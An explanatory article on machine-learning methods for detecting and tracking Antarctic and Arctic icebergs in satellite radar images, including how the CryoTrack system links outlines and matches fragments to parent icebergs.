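By 2017 a program by Mazur and colleagues had raised recall to 96 percent, but an operator had to set its thresholds for every image and check for missed icebergs afterwards. One collection covering the Antarctic coast from 2014 to 2020 contains 69,586 radar images.

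### Learning from examples

In 2019, Mauro Barbat, then at the Federal University of Rio Grande in Brazil, and colleagues published a detector that needed much less help. His doctoral thesis, *Distribuição de icebergs no oceano austral através de inteligência artificial* (Barbat, 2020), includes the paper and describes how the detector works. The detector first groups neighbouring pixels of similar brightness into patches, ideally one per iceberg. It then calculates 32 properties of each patch, such as average brightness, texture and roundness of outline.

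Five classifiers vote on whether the patch is an iceberg, and more confident votes count for more. Each classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees built from examples, and each uses a different selection of properties. One uses only shape, for instance, and another only brightness. The program starts with just 100 examples, half of them icebergs. It can add a new object to the examples if all five classifiers are confident about it and adding it improves the program's accuracy.

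Barbat and colleagues ran the detector on 586 Envisat images of the Weddell Sea and on a 1997 radar mosaic of the whole Antarctic coast, and found 9,512 icebergs. They reported 97.5 percent accuracy, with 2.3 percent false alarms and 3.3 percent misses. On a test set of 1,850 objects, the five classifiers together missed 3 percent of the icebergs, while the one that used only brightness missed 19 percent. The team later mapped icebergs along the Antarctic coast in 1997, 2000 and 2008, removing 616 false detections by hand.

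Evans and colleagues doubt that the detector is as accurate as these figures suggest. Part of Barbat's test was to run the program and then check its results for false alarms and obvious misses. Someone who has already seen the program's outline may accept a poor one, and dark icebergs are easy for people to miss as well. When Evans and colleagues tried the method near Thwaites Glacier with Barbat's settings, it merged the largest iceberg there, B-22A, with the background.

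They also checked their own detector after the fact, in a similar way, on four images. Its average precision was 0.81 when partial and merged icebergs counted as correct. When only properly outlined icebergs counted, it was 0.69, the same as the average for those four images when measured against outlines drawn independently by hand. Lenient counting, rather than checking afterwards, therefore inflated the precision in this test.

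### A neural network for giant icebergs

Braakmann-Folgmann and colleagues took on the narrower task of accurately outlining icebergs big enough for the U.S. National Ice Center to track, to measure how fast those icebergs shrink. Because the center publishes the icebergs' positions, the team could crop a satellite image to a square with the iceberg near the middle.

One earlier method used a U-net, a type of neural network first developed for medical images. The first half of the network condenses the image in stages while picking out patterns. The second half expands the result back to full size and gives each pixel a probability of being iceberg. Direct links between the halves preserve fine detail that would otherwise be lost when the image is condensed.

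The team had 191 images of seven icebergs, with areas from 54 to 1,052 square kilometres, and outlined every one by hand. They trained seven networks, leaving a different iceberg out each time, and tested each network on the iceberg it had not seen. They scored the results with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The U-net scored 0.84 when measured by pixel, and two simpler methods each scored 0.62. The U-net's median error in area was 4.1 percent, close to the 2 to 4 percent uncertainty of a hand-drawn outline. It took less than a hundredth of a second to produce each outline.

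The network failed completely on some images, which the median doesn't show. The F1 score fell to 0.34 when a lot of coast was in view, because the network often picked the coast instead of the iceberg. It fell to 0.12 for dark icebergs, of which the team had only ten images. The network also missed a third of B-31, which appeared larger in the images than any iceberg in its training set. The researchers expect more training images to help with large icebergs, and possibly with dark ones.

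The program's last step keeps the largest connected patch of ice and deletes everything else, including any pieces that have just broken off, so more training would not make it suitable for building iceberg family trees.

### The British Antarctic Survey's detector

Ben Evans, who later led the work on CryoTrack, and his colleagues at BAS built a detector to find every iceberg of about 0.1 square kilometres or more in an image. They designed it for the waters just off a glacier, where icebergs crowd together in sea ice, because an iceberg has to be found there to know which glacier it came from.

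The method is unsupervised, so it needs no labelled examples. It uses radar images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites, with pixels 40 metres across. The radar sends out waves that vibrate horizontally and records the horizontally and vertically polarised parts of the echo separately. Scattering inside ice tends to turn some of the waves vertical, so using both recordings distinguishes icebergs from sea ice better than using one.

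After masking out the land and correcting for the loss of brightness across the image, the program goes through these steps:

1. It combines the two brightness values of each pixel into one number that keeps as much of the variation as possible.
2. It takes about one pixel in a thousand and sorts this sample into groups by brightness. It starts by assuming a single group with a bell-shaped spread of values, and adds another, up to a maximum of five, when the existing groups explain the data poorly.
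3. It assigns every pixel in the image to a group, but accepts only the assignments it is most confident about. Accepted pixels in the brightest group count as iceberg.
4. It sets the accepted pixels aside and repeats the process on the rest. As the easy pixels disappear, even rare icebergs make up a large enough share of the remainder to form a group of their own.

The program needs a way to know when to stop, because sooner or later the brightest pixels left are sea ice. It uses a measure of shape called solidity:

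solidity = area of the object / area inside a rubber band stretched around it

A square has a solidity of 1, and a plus sign made of five equal squares has a solidity of 5/7, or 0.71. Icebergs are compact, while bright patches of sea ice have ragged edges and low solidity. After each round, the program checks the solidity of all the objects found so far. While icebergs dominate, most values are high, with a thin tail of low ones. When the distribution starts to become less lopsided, the program is picking up sea ice, so it goes back to the previous round.

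Random choices affect the result, so the program runs 50 times on each image and records how often it classified each pixel as iceberg. It then chooses the cut-off that gives the most solid set of objects. The method assumes that every image contains at least one iceberg, so it labels sea ice as icebergs when there are none.

Evans and colleagues tested the method on eight images taken between October 2019 and September 2020, in which they had outlined 4,106 icebergs by hand. They scored it both by pixel and by whole iceberg. An iceberg counted as found if the rectangles around the detected object and the hand-drawn outline overlapped by at least half of the total area they covered together.

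| Date of image | F1 score, pixels | Precision, whole icebergs | Recall, whole icebergs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2019 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 27 November 2019 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 19 January 2020 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 14 March 2020 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 19 April 2020 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 11 June 2020 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 17 August 2020 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 15 September 2020 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

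The average F1 score was 0.96 for pixels but only 0.73 for whole icebergs. The program is good at identifying ice that came from land, but less good at finding where one iceberg ends and another begins. In March, it split one hand-drawn iceberg into 55 pieces. The researchers attribute most of the false icebergs to this kind of splitting, especially on the uneven surface of B-22A. That explanation does not fit April, when 309 of the 760 detected objects touched no hand-drawn iceberg. Sea ice was probably the main cause that month.

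The pixel score is excellent, and it matters most for measuring the total area of icebergs. The score for whole icebergs matters more for tracing lineages, because a tracking program could record a breakup that never happened if a detector draws B-22A as one outline in one image and as dozens in the next.

BAS announced the detector in November 2023 in *Using AI to track icebergs*, which reports that it found almost 30,000 icebergs. The exact figure, 29,739, is the sum over eight images of the same waters, so it counts an iceberg each time it appears. BAS described the tool as the first step towards tracking most Antarctic icebergs through their whole life cycle. The next step, according to the paper, is to develop programs that follow icebergs and their lineages from calving, through each breakup, until they are too small to detect.

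### Following an iceberg from image to image

Automatic trackers existed before CryoTrack, but they did not link fragments to the icebergs they broke from. In *Automated iceberg tracking with a machine learning approach applied to SAR imagery*, Barbat, Rackow and colleagues (2021) added tracking to the 2019 detector and tested it on 1,213 Envisat images of the Weddell Sea from 2002 to 2011.

Their program recognises an iceberg mainly by its shape. Barbat explains that it measures the distance from the iceberg's centre to its edge in every direction, then sorts these distances by size, so the list is the same whichever way the iceberg is facing. Silva and Bigg had used a similar idea. Sorting also discards the order of the distances around the edge, so icebergs of different shapes can have similar lists. The program also uses the iceberg's length, width, area and perimeter.

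It then compares the lists for two sightings, x and y, in three ways. One is cross-correlation, which measures how closely the two lists rise and fall together. The others are the share of values they have in common and the overall distance between them:

shared values = |x ∩ y| / |x ∪ y|

distance = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …)

The program accepts a match only if the similarity is at least 80 percent by all three measures. The sightings must also be less than 60 days apart and close enough together for an iceberg of that size to have drifted between them. After each match, the program replaces the old list with the new one, so it can still match an iceberg that gradually changes a good deal over the years.

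The program followed 414 icebergs this way, with areas from 3.4 to 3,612 square kilometres, and re-detected them 3,134 times. Its track of the giant iceberg A-22A agreed well with the National Ice Center's, and it recognised the iceberg again even after a long gap. Many more icebergs appeared in the images, but the program could not match them reliably from one image to another.

A sudden break causes problems that gradual melting does not. Suppose a rectangular iceberg is 20 kilometres long and 10 wide. The distances from its centre to its edge range from 5 kilometres, at the middle of a long side, to 11.2 at the corners. If a strip 5 kilometres wide breaks off one end, the main piece is 15 kilometres by 10, with distances from 5 to 9, and the program might still recognise it. The child is 5 kilometres by 10, with distances from 2.5 to 5.6, so almost none of its distances match its parent's.

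The team had hoped that the measure of shared values would help with broken icebergs, because part of the old edge survives on each piece. But the program requires all three measures to pass, so it still rejects a match that passes this one and fails another. The program also removes a pair of sightings from the search once it has matched them, so at most one piece can continue the parent's track. Any other piece that it detects again starts its own track as a new iceberg. Barbat acknowledges that some of these "new" icebergs were probably pieces of known ones, and leaves open how to assign them to their parents.

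This gap affects the estimates of fresh water. The 2021 paper adds up all the losses in area and estimates that the icebergs lose about 683 billion tonnes a year. Barbat, Rackow and colleagues point out that the lost ice could have become meltwater, new child icebergs or both. An earlier draft in Barbat's thesis, which fitted a straight line to each iceberg's area over time, gave only 199 billion tonnes.

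Koo, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-automated tracking of iceberg B43 using Sentinel-1 SAR images*, also used distances from the centre, but followed a single giant iceberg. A person drew its first outline, and the program searched later images for the iceberg whose distances had the most similar distribution. The program always compares icebergs with the first outline, so changes add up, and a large break can make even the main piece unrecognisable. The method has no step for linking the other pieces to it. Koo, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automated detection and tracking of medium-large icebergs from Sentinel-1 imagery*, automated both detection and tracking, and included many smaller icebergs.

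### Detectors in 2025

Newer detectors use more powerful neural networks, but these usually need many labelled examples, and labelled radar images of icebergs are scarce. Researchers can get round this by reusing a network already trained on other pictures. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Icebergs in Sea Ice and Open Water* (2025), a study from Memorial University of Newfoundland and the research organisation C-CORE, does this for the waters off eastern Canada. Its program divides images from Canada's RADARSAT Constellation satellites into squares 5 kilometres wide and sorts them into open water and sea ice, each with or without icebergs. It classifies 96.5 percent of the squares correctly.

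In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Icebergs in Sea Ice Using SAR Imagery*, a conference paper from July 2025, Jafari, Taylor and Karami reached 98 percent in sea ice by combining three pretrained networks with weather data and simple brightness statistics. The statistics alone reached 95 percent, while a network the team trained from scratch reached 83 percent. The combined program still missed icebergs with weak echoes and those at the boundary between sea ice and open water, and it mistook thick sea ice for icebergs. It could not yet give ships timely warnings because the weather data arrive more than a month late.

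Both programs report whether a square contains an iceberg, but they don't outline it. Many icebergs in these images cover only one to three pixels, so they have no shape that a tracker could use.

Labelling icebergs is slow even in favourable conditions. For *Feasibility of Deep Learning-Based Iceberg Detection in Land-Fast Arctic Sea Ice* (2025), researchers at Lancaster University labelled 2,344 icebergs near Franz Josef Land, in the Russian Arctic. Sea ice attached to the coast holds the icebergs there still, so the team could check each one against an ordinary satellite photograph taken hours before or after the radar image. Their network reached a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.68. Recall over all the icebergs present would be lower, because the one person who drew the labels left out doubtful cases and icebergs that did not show up on radar. The study cites an earlier network for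 telling icebergs from ships, which had an F1 score of only 0.53. Its developers blamed the lack of labelled icebergs.

Harcourt, Shahin and colleagues (2025), in *Structural weaknesses in ice mélange revealed by high resolution ICEYE SAR imagery*, tried Meta's Segment Anything Model, which needs no iceberg labels. It was trained on millions of pictures of all kinds and outlines whatever objects it finds in an image. At Helheim Glacier in Greenland, it picked out icebergs larger than 0.1 square kilometres from the dense mixture of icebergs and sea ice in front of the glacier. It worked well in both summer and winter, while a texture-based method worked less well in winter, when the whole mixture freezes together. The images came from ICEYE, a commercial satellite company, and show details a few metres across. But each covers only 30 by 50 kilometres, and the researchers had to order them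 in advance, whereas the Sentinel-1 images that BAS used are free and 410 kilometres wide.

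## How CryoTrack follows an iceberg that keeps its shape

CryoTrack first links an iceberg's outlines into a path, called a tracklet, for as long as the iceberg keeps roughly the same shape. It then tries to fit newly appeared icebergs into larger, earlier ones, like jigsaw pieces. The first step does much the same job as Barbat's tracker, but uses a program written for biologists.

### Icebergs and living cells

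Evans and colleagues regard tracking living cells in microscope films as the nearest equivalent to tracking icebergs, because most other tracking programs follow objects that stay the same. Cells move, change shape, divide and die, and biologists want to identify each cell from one image to the next and trace its descent.

The comparison goes back at least to a workshop at BAS in July 2022. According to its notes, *Object fingerprinting and tracking* (2022), the participants discussed icebergs alongside cells, oilseed plants and groups of walruses seen from space, and asked how far one program, Btrack, could follow them all. Alan Lowe, one of Btrack's developers, attended the workshop and later extended the program for the iceberg work. He is also an author of the CryoTrack paper.

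In *Automated Deep Lineage Tree Analysis Using a Bayesian Single Cell Tracking Approach* (2021), Ulicna, Vallardi and colleagues used Btrack on 44 films of dog kidney cells, each about 80 hours long. Btrack built family trees containing more than 20,000 cells, and some of the trees were eight generations deep.

Icebergs are harder to track than cells. The cell films had a new image every four minutes, so a cell had little time to move or change in between. The BAS researchers expected an image of the same icebergs every four days at best, and in the CI2D3 Database, the hand-drawn record on which they tested CryoTrack, the target interval between images was two weeks. An iceberg can drift hundreds of kilometres between sightings. Icebergs also vary far more in size than cells. The largest in the CI2D3 Database has more than 2,000 times the area of the smallest that the operators followed.

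Icebergs also divide differently from cells. A cell normally splits into two, and Btrack allows for no more than two daughters, but a large iceberg can break into many pieces at once. Evans and colleagues knew of no existing tracker designed for that. Icebergs also have no equivalent of the stages before a cell divides, when the material in its nucleus visibly condenses. Ulicna and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise these stages, which helped Btrack to identify cell divisions.

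### Outlines and dates

CryoTrack works only from outlines because every detector can supply them. If a detector marks icebergs pixel by pixel, a simple conversion turns each patch into an outline. Only some detectors record brightness or texture, and those values are not comparable between types of image. The choice was also practical, because the team had the CI2D3 outlines but not the radar images behind them.

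Most cell trackers also find the cells first and link them afterwards. *Ultrack*, a recent paper on cell tracking, points out that mistakes from the first step build up over time. CryoTrack largely avoided this problem in its test because people had drawn the outlines.

Evans and colleagues used only the part of the database around Petermann Glacier and Nares Strait. They expected tracking to be hardest there, with the most small icebergs and the most icebergs close together. But they also kept the area small to limit the gaps between observations, which made the task easier. No satellite image covers the whole region, so most of it is unobserved on any given date, and the larger the region, the longer the gaps at any one place.

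The team numbered in order the 706 dates between 2008 and 2013 on which the database had at least one outline in the area. CryoTrack measures time in steps from one date to the next and treats all steps as equally long, although the real intervals vary and average about three days.

Suppose a satellite image shows an iceberg in the fjord on 1 March and the next image of the fjord is from 15 March. If there are images of other places on four dates in between, the iceberg reappears five time steps later. If there are images for every day in between, it reappears fourteen time steps later, even though the gap is still 14 days. Evans and colleagues call their treatment of time "simplistic" and leave a better one to future work. Uneven time steps were already on the wish list at the 2022 workshop.

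### Why every outline has 256 points

Before comparing icebergs, CryoTrack redraws each outline with 256 evenly spaced points, whatever the iceberg's size. Evans and colleagues did not explain this number in their July 2025 preprint, and both referees asked for the reason. One suggested that a large iceberg should have more points because its shape is more complex.

In *Response to Anonymous Reviewer #1*, the team first cites computing time. A person clicking around an iceberg produces a few hundred points at most, but a program that traces the outline pixel by pixel could produce tens or hundreds of thousands. The second half of CryoTrack compares every short stretch of one outline with every short stretch of another, which takes about 65,000 comparisons when each outline has 256 points and would take ten billion if each had 100,000.

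The team used a fixed number of points rather than a fixed spacing, such as one every 100 metres, because they suspect that iceberg edges are somewhat fractal, meaning that they look similar at every scale, as coastlines do. If so, outlines sampled at the same spacing would show similar bumps whether the iceberg was large or small, and would be harder to tell apart. With a fixed number of points, the spacing grows with the iceberg. The bumps that remain on a large iceberg's outline therefore tend to be bigger in metres, which helps the program favour matches between icebergs of similar size. The researchers acknowledge that there is little evidence yet for the fractal idea.

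The points are much closer together on a small iceberg's outline than on a large one's. A square iceberg of 0.25 square kilometres has a perimeter of 2 kilometres, so its points are about 8 metres apart, far closer than the 100-metre resolution of most of the radar images. On a square iceberg of 248 square kilometres, the size of the 2010 Petermann iceberg just before it broke in two, the points are about 250 metres apart. As a result, the small outline has many more points than it needs to show the real detail, and the large outline loses some detail.

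The researchers acknowledge that a fixed spacing in metres might work better for matching a small piece to a much larger parent, but they gave priority to large icebergs, which carry the most fresh water. They chose 256 as a compromise between detail and computing time.

### Five numbers for each iceberg

For the first half of the method, CryoTrack reduces each outline to five numbers. Three are the iceberg's area, length and perimeter. These can't distinguish an iceberg with a bay in its side from one of similar size and proportions with a blunt corner, so the other two numbers describe the shape in more detail.

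To get them, the program first describes the outline as a sum of waves, using a method that Kuhl and Giardina published in 1982. Imagine walking once around the iceberg's edge and noting your east–west position x and north–south position y as you go. Both rise and fall and return to where they started, so sines and cosines can approximate them:

x(t) = A₀ + Σ [aₙ cos(2πnt/T) + bₙ sin(2πnt/T)]

y(t) = C₀ + Σ [cₙ cos(2πnt/T) + dₙ sin(2πnt/T)]

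Here t is the distance walked so far, T is the whole perimeter, and A₀ and C₀ set the shape's position on the map. The sums run from n = 1 to n = 10, hence "10th-order" in the paper's term "10th-order elliptical Fourier descriptors". The terms for n = 1 draw an ellipse, and each higher n adds finer detail. For a circle with a radius of 5 kilometres, a₁ and d₁ are both 5 and every other coefficient is zero, but a bay or a sharp corner needs many terms.

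Each order has four coefficients, so ten orders give 40. CryoTrack calculates them with PyEFD, a free software package. An iceberg drifts and turns, so the program leaves out A₀ and C₀ and rotates every shape to a standard direction. PyEFD can also scale every shape to the same size, but Evans and colleagues did not use that option, because size helps tell icebergs apart.

Next, a method called UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) reduces the 40 coefficients to two numbers. It treats each outline as a point in a 40-dimensional space, where outlines with similar coefficients lie close together. It finds each point's nearest neighbours, then arranges all the points on a flat map, keeping neighbours together as far as it can. An outline's two coordinates on this map are the last two of its five numbers. Unlike area or length, neither coordinate has a meaning of its own, and long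 distances on the map are a poor guide to how much two shapes differ.

Finally, the program rescales each of the five measures to run from 0 to 1, because an area in square metres would otherwise outweigh everything else. Btrack does not do this itself, and its guide, *Using features during tracking*, advises users to do so beforehand.

Because iceberg sizes differ so much, area hardly helps to tell small icebergs apart after rescaling. On a linear scale where an iceberg of 250 square kilometres scores 1 for area, one of 0.25 square kilometres scores 0.001 and one of 1 square kilometre scores 0.004. The program therefore has to rely mainly on the two map coordinates to separate small icebergs. The 2022 workshop notes describe the same problem in general terms, calling the skewed range of sizes possibly unique to icebergs and suggesting "more intelligent normalisation".

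### How Btrack links the outlines

Btrack is short for Bayesian Tracker. At each time step, it builds a table with a row for each of the N existing tracklets and a column for each of the M new outlines, plus one more column for the possibility that the iceberg is lost. Each cell holds a probability, and each row adds up to 1. The idea comes from video surveillance. Narayana and Haverkamp's *A Bayesian Algorithm for Tracking Multiple Moving Objects in Outdoor Surveillance Video* (2007) used colour and position to match moving objects between frames, and allowed the program to lose an object and find it again.

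Btrack normally predicts where each object will be next by assuming that its velocity stays constant. Evans and colleagues turned this off because icebergs move too erratically and the time steps are uneven. They also turned off Btrack's final stage, which assembles cell tracklets into family trees, because its rules do not suit icebergs. That leaves the table, which the program fills in by comparing shapes.

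It compares two icebergs by cosine distance. If u and v are their two lists of five numbers, then

cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows. The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and grows as the angle between them widens. It depends only on the proportions among the five numbers, so if all five doubled, it would still be 0.

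The program makes this comparison only for icebergs within 100 kilometres of each other. Within that range, a lookalike 90 kilometres away is as good a candidate as one nearby. The limit is fairly tight for fast icebergs. At their average pace, those from the 2010 Petermann calving would travel more than 100 kilometres within two weeks if they drifted in a straight line. Many travel less far because sea ice sometimes holds them in place.

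A small example shows how the table works. Suppose the program is following icebergs A and B, and the next date has two outlines. Outline 1 looks almost exactly like A. Outline 2 does not look much like either. With two outlines there are three possibilities for each iceberg, and the program starts by giving each a probability of 1/3. It then updates the probability of each link with Bayes' rule:

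new = (f × old) / (f × old + q × (1 − old))

Here f is the probability of the observed resemblance if the two outlines show the same iceberg, and q is its probability if they do not. The user sets q in advance; it is 0.1 in the example settings that Btrack's developers provide for cells. After each update, the program adjusts the rest of the row so that the whole row still adds up to 1.

Suppose that f is 0.9 for A and outline 1. The probability of that link rises from 0.33 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.067) = 0.82, and the other two possibilities for A fall to 0.09 each. Outline 2 is a poor match for A, with f = 0.02, so its probability falls to 0.02 and the others rise slightly. For B, suppose that f is 0.02 for outline 1 and 0.03 for outline 2. The finished table is:

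| Iceberg | Outline 1 | Outline 2 | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

The program picks the highest probability in each row. It adds outline 1 to A's tracklet and marks B as lost. Outline 2 has no tracklet, so the program starts one for it. This iceberg might have broken off a larger one, so the second half of CryoTrack looks for its parent.

B may have been outside the area that the satellite covered that day. The program therefore keeps B's tracklet open for six time steps, filling the gap with placeholders. It resumes the tracklet if a matching outline appears in that time and ends it otherwise. Six steps last about seventeen days on average, only slightly longer than the CI2D3 team's two-week target, so if the operators missed an iceberg once, its tracklet could easily end before they outlined it again.

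The researchers chose both the 100 kilometres and the six steps by experiment. A wider circle or a longer wait would find more true links but also produce more false ones. The best values depend on the region, how often satellites pass over it and how the icebergs there move, so both would probably need changing elsewhere.

One referee asked what would happen if two icebergs came so close that a detector outlined them as one. The team replied that both would seem to vanish and a new, larger iceberg would appear. If they separated within six steps with their shapes unchanged, the program would probably resume the original tracklets. If they stayed together longer, it would follow the combined shape as a single iceberg and treat the separation as a breakup. Cells can also merge. In *Tui*, Chang and Tsai (2026) describe a cell tracker that allows for this, and they say most others do not.

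### How well the five numbers separate icebergs

Evans and colleagues measured cosine distances between outlines in the database to test whether the five numbers can be used to tell icebergs apart. The median distance was 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ between outlines of the same iceberg at different times and 0.05 between outlines of different icebergs, more than ten million times as large. These distances correspond to angles of about 0.005 degrees and 18 degrees.

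The median distance between outlines of the same iceberg is far smaller than the median for different icebergs, partly because the CI2D3 operators copied and trimmed earlier outlines. Independent outlines would differ more. For example, if a second person drew an iceberg whose five numbers are 0.60, 0.70, 0.65, 0.20 and 0.80 with an area 5 percent larger and nothing else changed, the distance between the two versions would be about 0.0002. That is about 58,000 times the median for the same iceberg, but still far below the median for different ones. In practice, the perimeter and map coordinates would change too.

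Using the median for different icebergs as the comparison also favours the program. A single lookalike within 100 kilometres can cause a wrong match, and a median over many pairs doesn't show how similar the closest match is. This matters most for small icebergs, which are numerous and often have simple shapes.

CryoTrack sets no fixed limit on how much an iceberg may change between sightings. The value 0.05 is not a cut-off, and whether the program links two sightings depends on the probabilities in the table. An iceberg can therefore melt a little or lose pieces too small to detect and still keep its tracklet.

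### In what sense this is AI

Many AI programs are supervised, which means they learn from examples labelled with the right answers. The U-net for giant icebergs, for instance, learned from images in which people had outlined the iceberg. CryoTrack is unsupervised, so nobody trained it on pairs of outlines marked "same iceberg" or "different iceberg". The team knew of no suitable set of labelled images for training a supervised tracker, and they expected an unsupervised one to transfer more easily to other regions and other kinds of satellite data. Participants at the 2022 workshop had also noted that the new deep-learning trackers all needed "vast training sets".

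The part of this first half that comes closest to learning is UMAP, which arranges the shapes on its map according to patterns it finds in the data. The rest is geometry and probability, with settings chosen by people. There is no neural network, although Ulicna and colleagues used two in their work on cells, one to find the cells and another to recognise their stages. CryoTrack is AI in the broad sense that it automates a judgement that used to require an expert, and it has nothing in common with a chatbot. (The researchers did use one AI product of that newer kind, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, while writing the program.)

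Although CryoTrack is described as "unsupervised", the known answers played a part in its development. Evans and colleagues developed it on the same part of the CI2D3 Database that they used to test it, and they chose settings such as the search radius by trying different values there. A few settings can't be fitted to the known answers nearly as closely as the millions of adjustable numbers in a neural network, but some of them may suit Petermann's icebergs better than other icebergs.

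## How CryoTrack matches pieces to the iceberg they broke from

When an outline matches no iceberg CryoTrack is already following, the program starts a new tracklet and looks for a parent iceberg. Evans and colleagues reason that a newly seen iceberg has most probably broken off a larger one, especially if it is far from any glacier. The program treats the larger iceberg's last outline as the frame of a jigsaw puzzle and tries to fit the new pieces inside it.

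Ice melts from the edges between sightings, fragments too small to detect break off, and the recorded outlines are slightly wrong. The areas of the pieces therefore rarely add up to the area of the parent iceberg, and no two edges match perfectly. The program has to allow for these differences while still rejecting poor matches.

### Which icebergs could be the parent

An iceberg is a possible parent if it has vanished, meaning that its tracklet has ended, or if it is still there but has lost enough area to account for the new iceberg. For example, an iceberg that shrinks from 60 to 55 square kilometres between two images could be the parent of a new iceberg of 4 square kilometres, but not of one of 8.

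When the larger iceberg still exists, the program treats its previous outline (60 square kilometres) as the possible parent and its current outline (55 square kilometres) as one of the child pieces. It first fits the current outline into the previous one, which leaves a gap where the iceberg has lost ice. The new iceberg has to fit into that gap.

The CI2D3 operators' habit of copying and trimming outlines probably makes this step easier. If a trimmed outline is identical to the old one except at the break, the gap between them is exactly the area the operator trimmed away. Two outlines of the same iceberg drawn separately would also leave thin slivers around the rest of the edge.

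The program considers only parents that are larger than the child and were last seen within six time steps (about seventeen days) of the child's first appearance. If a fragment goes unobserved for longer than that after the breakup, the program cannot link it to its parent, no matter how well their edges fit.

### Tracing the drift backwards

A parent must also have been somewhere the child could have drifted from. The program checks this using the tracklets it has already built, which show how icebergs move in each part of the study area.

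The program first splits the tracklets into single time steps. If an iceberg moved 20 kilometres over four steps, the program divides this into four equal moves of 5 kilometres along a straight line. From all these moves, it estimates the typical drift at each point of a 25-by-25 grid covering the area. It does this with a standard tool from SciPy, a free software library, that fills in values between scattered measurements. According to SciPy's documentation, the result passes exactly through every measurement if the smoothing is set to 0. Evans and colleagues set it to 100,000, so their drift field shows the general pattern rather than each iceberg's detours.

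To find where a child came from, the program starts at the nearest grid point and traces the drift backwards, one step at a time, to the date of the possible parent's last outline. If icebergs in that area typically move 6 kilometres south per step, a parent last seen three steps earlier should have been about 18 kilometres farther north.

Not all icebergs follow the typical drift, so at each step the program spreads the estimate in a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5,000 metres. It accumulates the values over the steps and rescales them to between 0 and 1. An iceberg remains a possible parent if the value at its last position is above 0.05.

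Because of the rescaling, 0.05 does not mean a 5 percent chance. It means roughly that the position is a twentieth as likely as the best one. For a single step, a bell curve falls to a twentieth of its peak at this distance:

d = 5,000 × √(2 × ln 20) ≈ 12,200 metres

A parent seen one step earlier must therefore have been within about 12 kilometres of the expected position. If the errors of successive steps are independent, the limit is about 30 kilometres for a parent seen six steps earlier. Both are well below the 100-kilometre radius within which the program links sightings of an unbroken iceberg. One of the paper's referees asked whether the two search areas were the same. *Response to Anonymous Reviewer #1* explains that only the 100-kilometre radius is fixed, while the search area for parents depends on the observed drift and the time between sightings.

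The program uses a spread of 5,000 metres in both directions of the map, a compromise between the drift field's standard deviations of 3,392 metres in one direction and 8,662 in the other. With a spread of 8,662 metres, the limit for a single step would be 21 kilometres instead of 12, so the filter may exclude some true parents in the direction where drift varies most. The field also depends only on location, so it gives the same drift in summer as in winter, when sea ice can hold icebergs still, and the same drift for a time step of one day as for a longer one.

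### Describing an edge by its bumps and notches

For each parent that passes the filter, the program looks for a stretch of edge that the parent and child share. A piece from the rim of an iceberg keeps part of the old edge, but its other sides are new and match nothing on the parent's outline.

The child has usually drifted and turned since the breakup, so CryoTrack can't use its coordinates to match it to its parent. Instead, it describes the small bumps and notches along each edge. It first draws a smooth version of the outline with the same kind of Fourier fit it uses for tracklets, but with five orders of waves instead of ten, which is enough to capture an iceberg's broad shape but leaves out most of the detail.

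The program then measures the distance from each of the outline's 256 points to the nearest point on the smooth curve. The distance is negative where the real edge lies outside the curve. A bump that sticks out 200 metres gives −200, and a notch 150 metres deep gives 150. The resulting list of 256 numbers describes the detail of the edge and does not change when the iceberg drifts or turns.

A referee pointed out that the numbers also depend on where the 256 points fall, so two identical icebergs could have different lists. The team agreed this was possible but did not expect it to matter much as long as the program always spaces the points the same way.

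A child's smooth curve also differs from its parent's, even beside an edge they share, because the two icebergs have different overall shapes. The same bumps should appear in both lists, but with somewhat different values, especially near the corners where the old edge meets the new break.

### Dynamic time warping

CryoTrack slides along both outlines and compares every ten-point stretch of the child's list with every ten-point stretch of the parent's. Comparing the lists strictly point by point would work badly, because the same notch might begin one point later on one outline than on the other.

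Dynamic time warping avoids this problem by stretching parts of one sequence to match the other. It was first used in speech recognition, where the same word can be spoken quickly or slowly. CryoTrack uses position along the edge instead of time.

Take two stretches, shortened to five points for simplicity:

x = (0, 2, 5, 2, 2)

y = (0, 0, 2, 5, 2)

Both contain a notch of the same depth, but the notch comes one point later in y. The point-by-point differences are 0, 2, 3, 3 and 0, which total 8.

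Mueller (2007), in *Dynamic Time Warping*, sets out the rules for a better comparison. The first values of the two sequences must be matched with each other, and so must the last. The matches have to keep the order of both sequences and leave no value out, but one value may match several neighbouring values in the other sequence. The warping distance is the smallest total difference that these rules allow, and this formula finds it without trying every possibility:

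D(n, m) = |xₙ − yₘ| + min{D(n−1, m−1), D(n−1, m), D(n, m−1)}

D(n, m) is the lowest cost of matching the first n values of x with the first m values of y. To calculate it, the program takes the difference between the two current values and adds the smallest of three results it already has: the ones diagonally above, directly above and to the left in a table. Along the top row and the left column, only one earlier result is available. For the example, the finished table is:

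| | y = 0 | y = 0 | y = 2 | y = 5 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| x = 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| x = 5 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| x = 2 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| x = 2 | 11 | 11 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

In the second row, for instance, the 3 under y = 5 is the difference between 2 and 5, plus the smallest of the neighbouring results (2, 7 and 0). The number at the bottom right, 0, is the warping distance. The single 0 in x matches both zeros in y, the 2 and the 5 match the same values in y, and the last two values of x both match the final 2 in y.

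CryoTrack uses a free package that calculates distance slightly differently. By default, it squares each difference, adds the squares and takes the square root of the total, as Meert explains in *dtaidistance.dtw*. Comparing the example point by point would then give √22, or about 4.7, but the warping distance would still be 0. The default settings also add no penalty for stretching.

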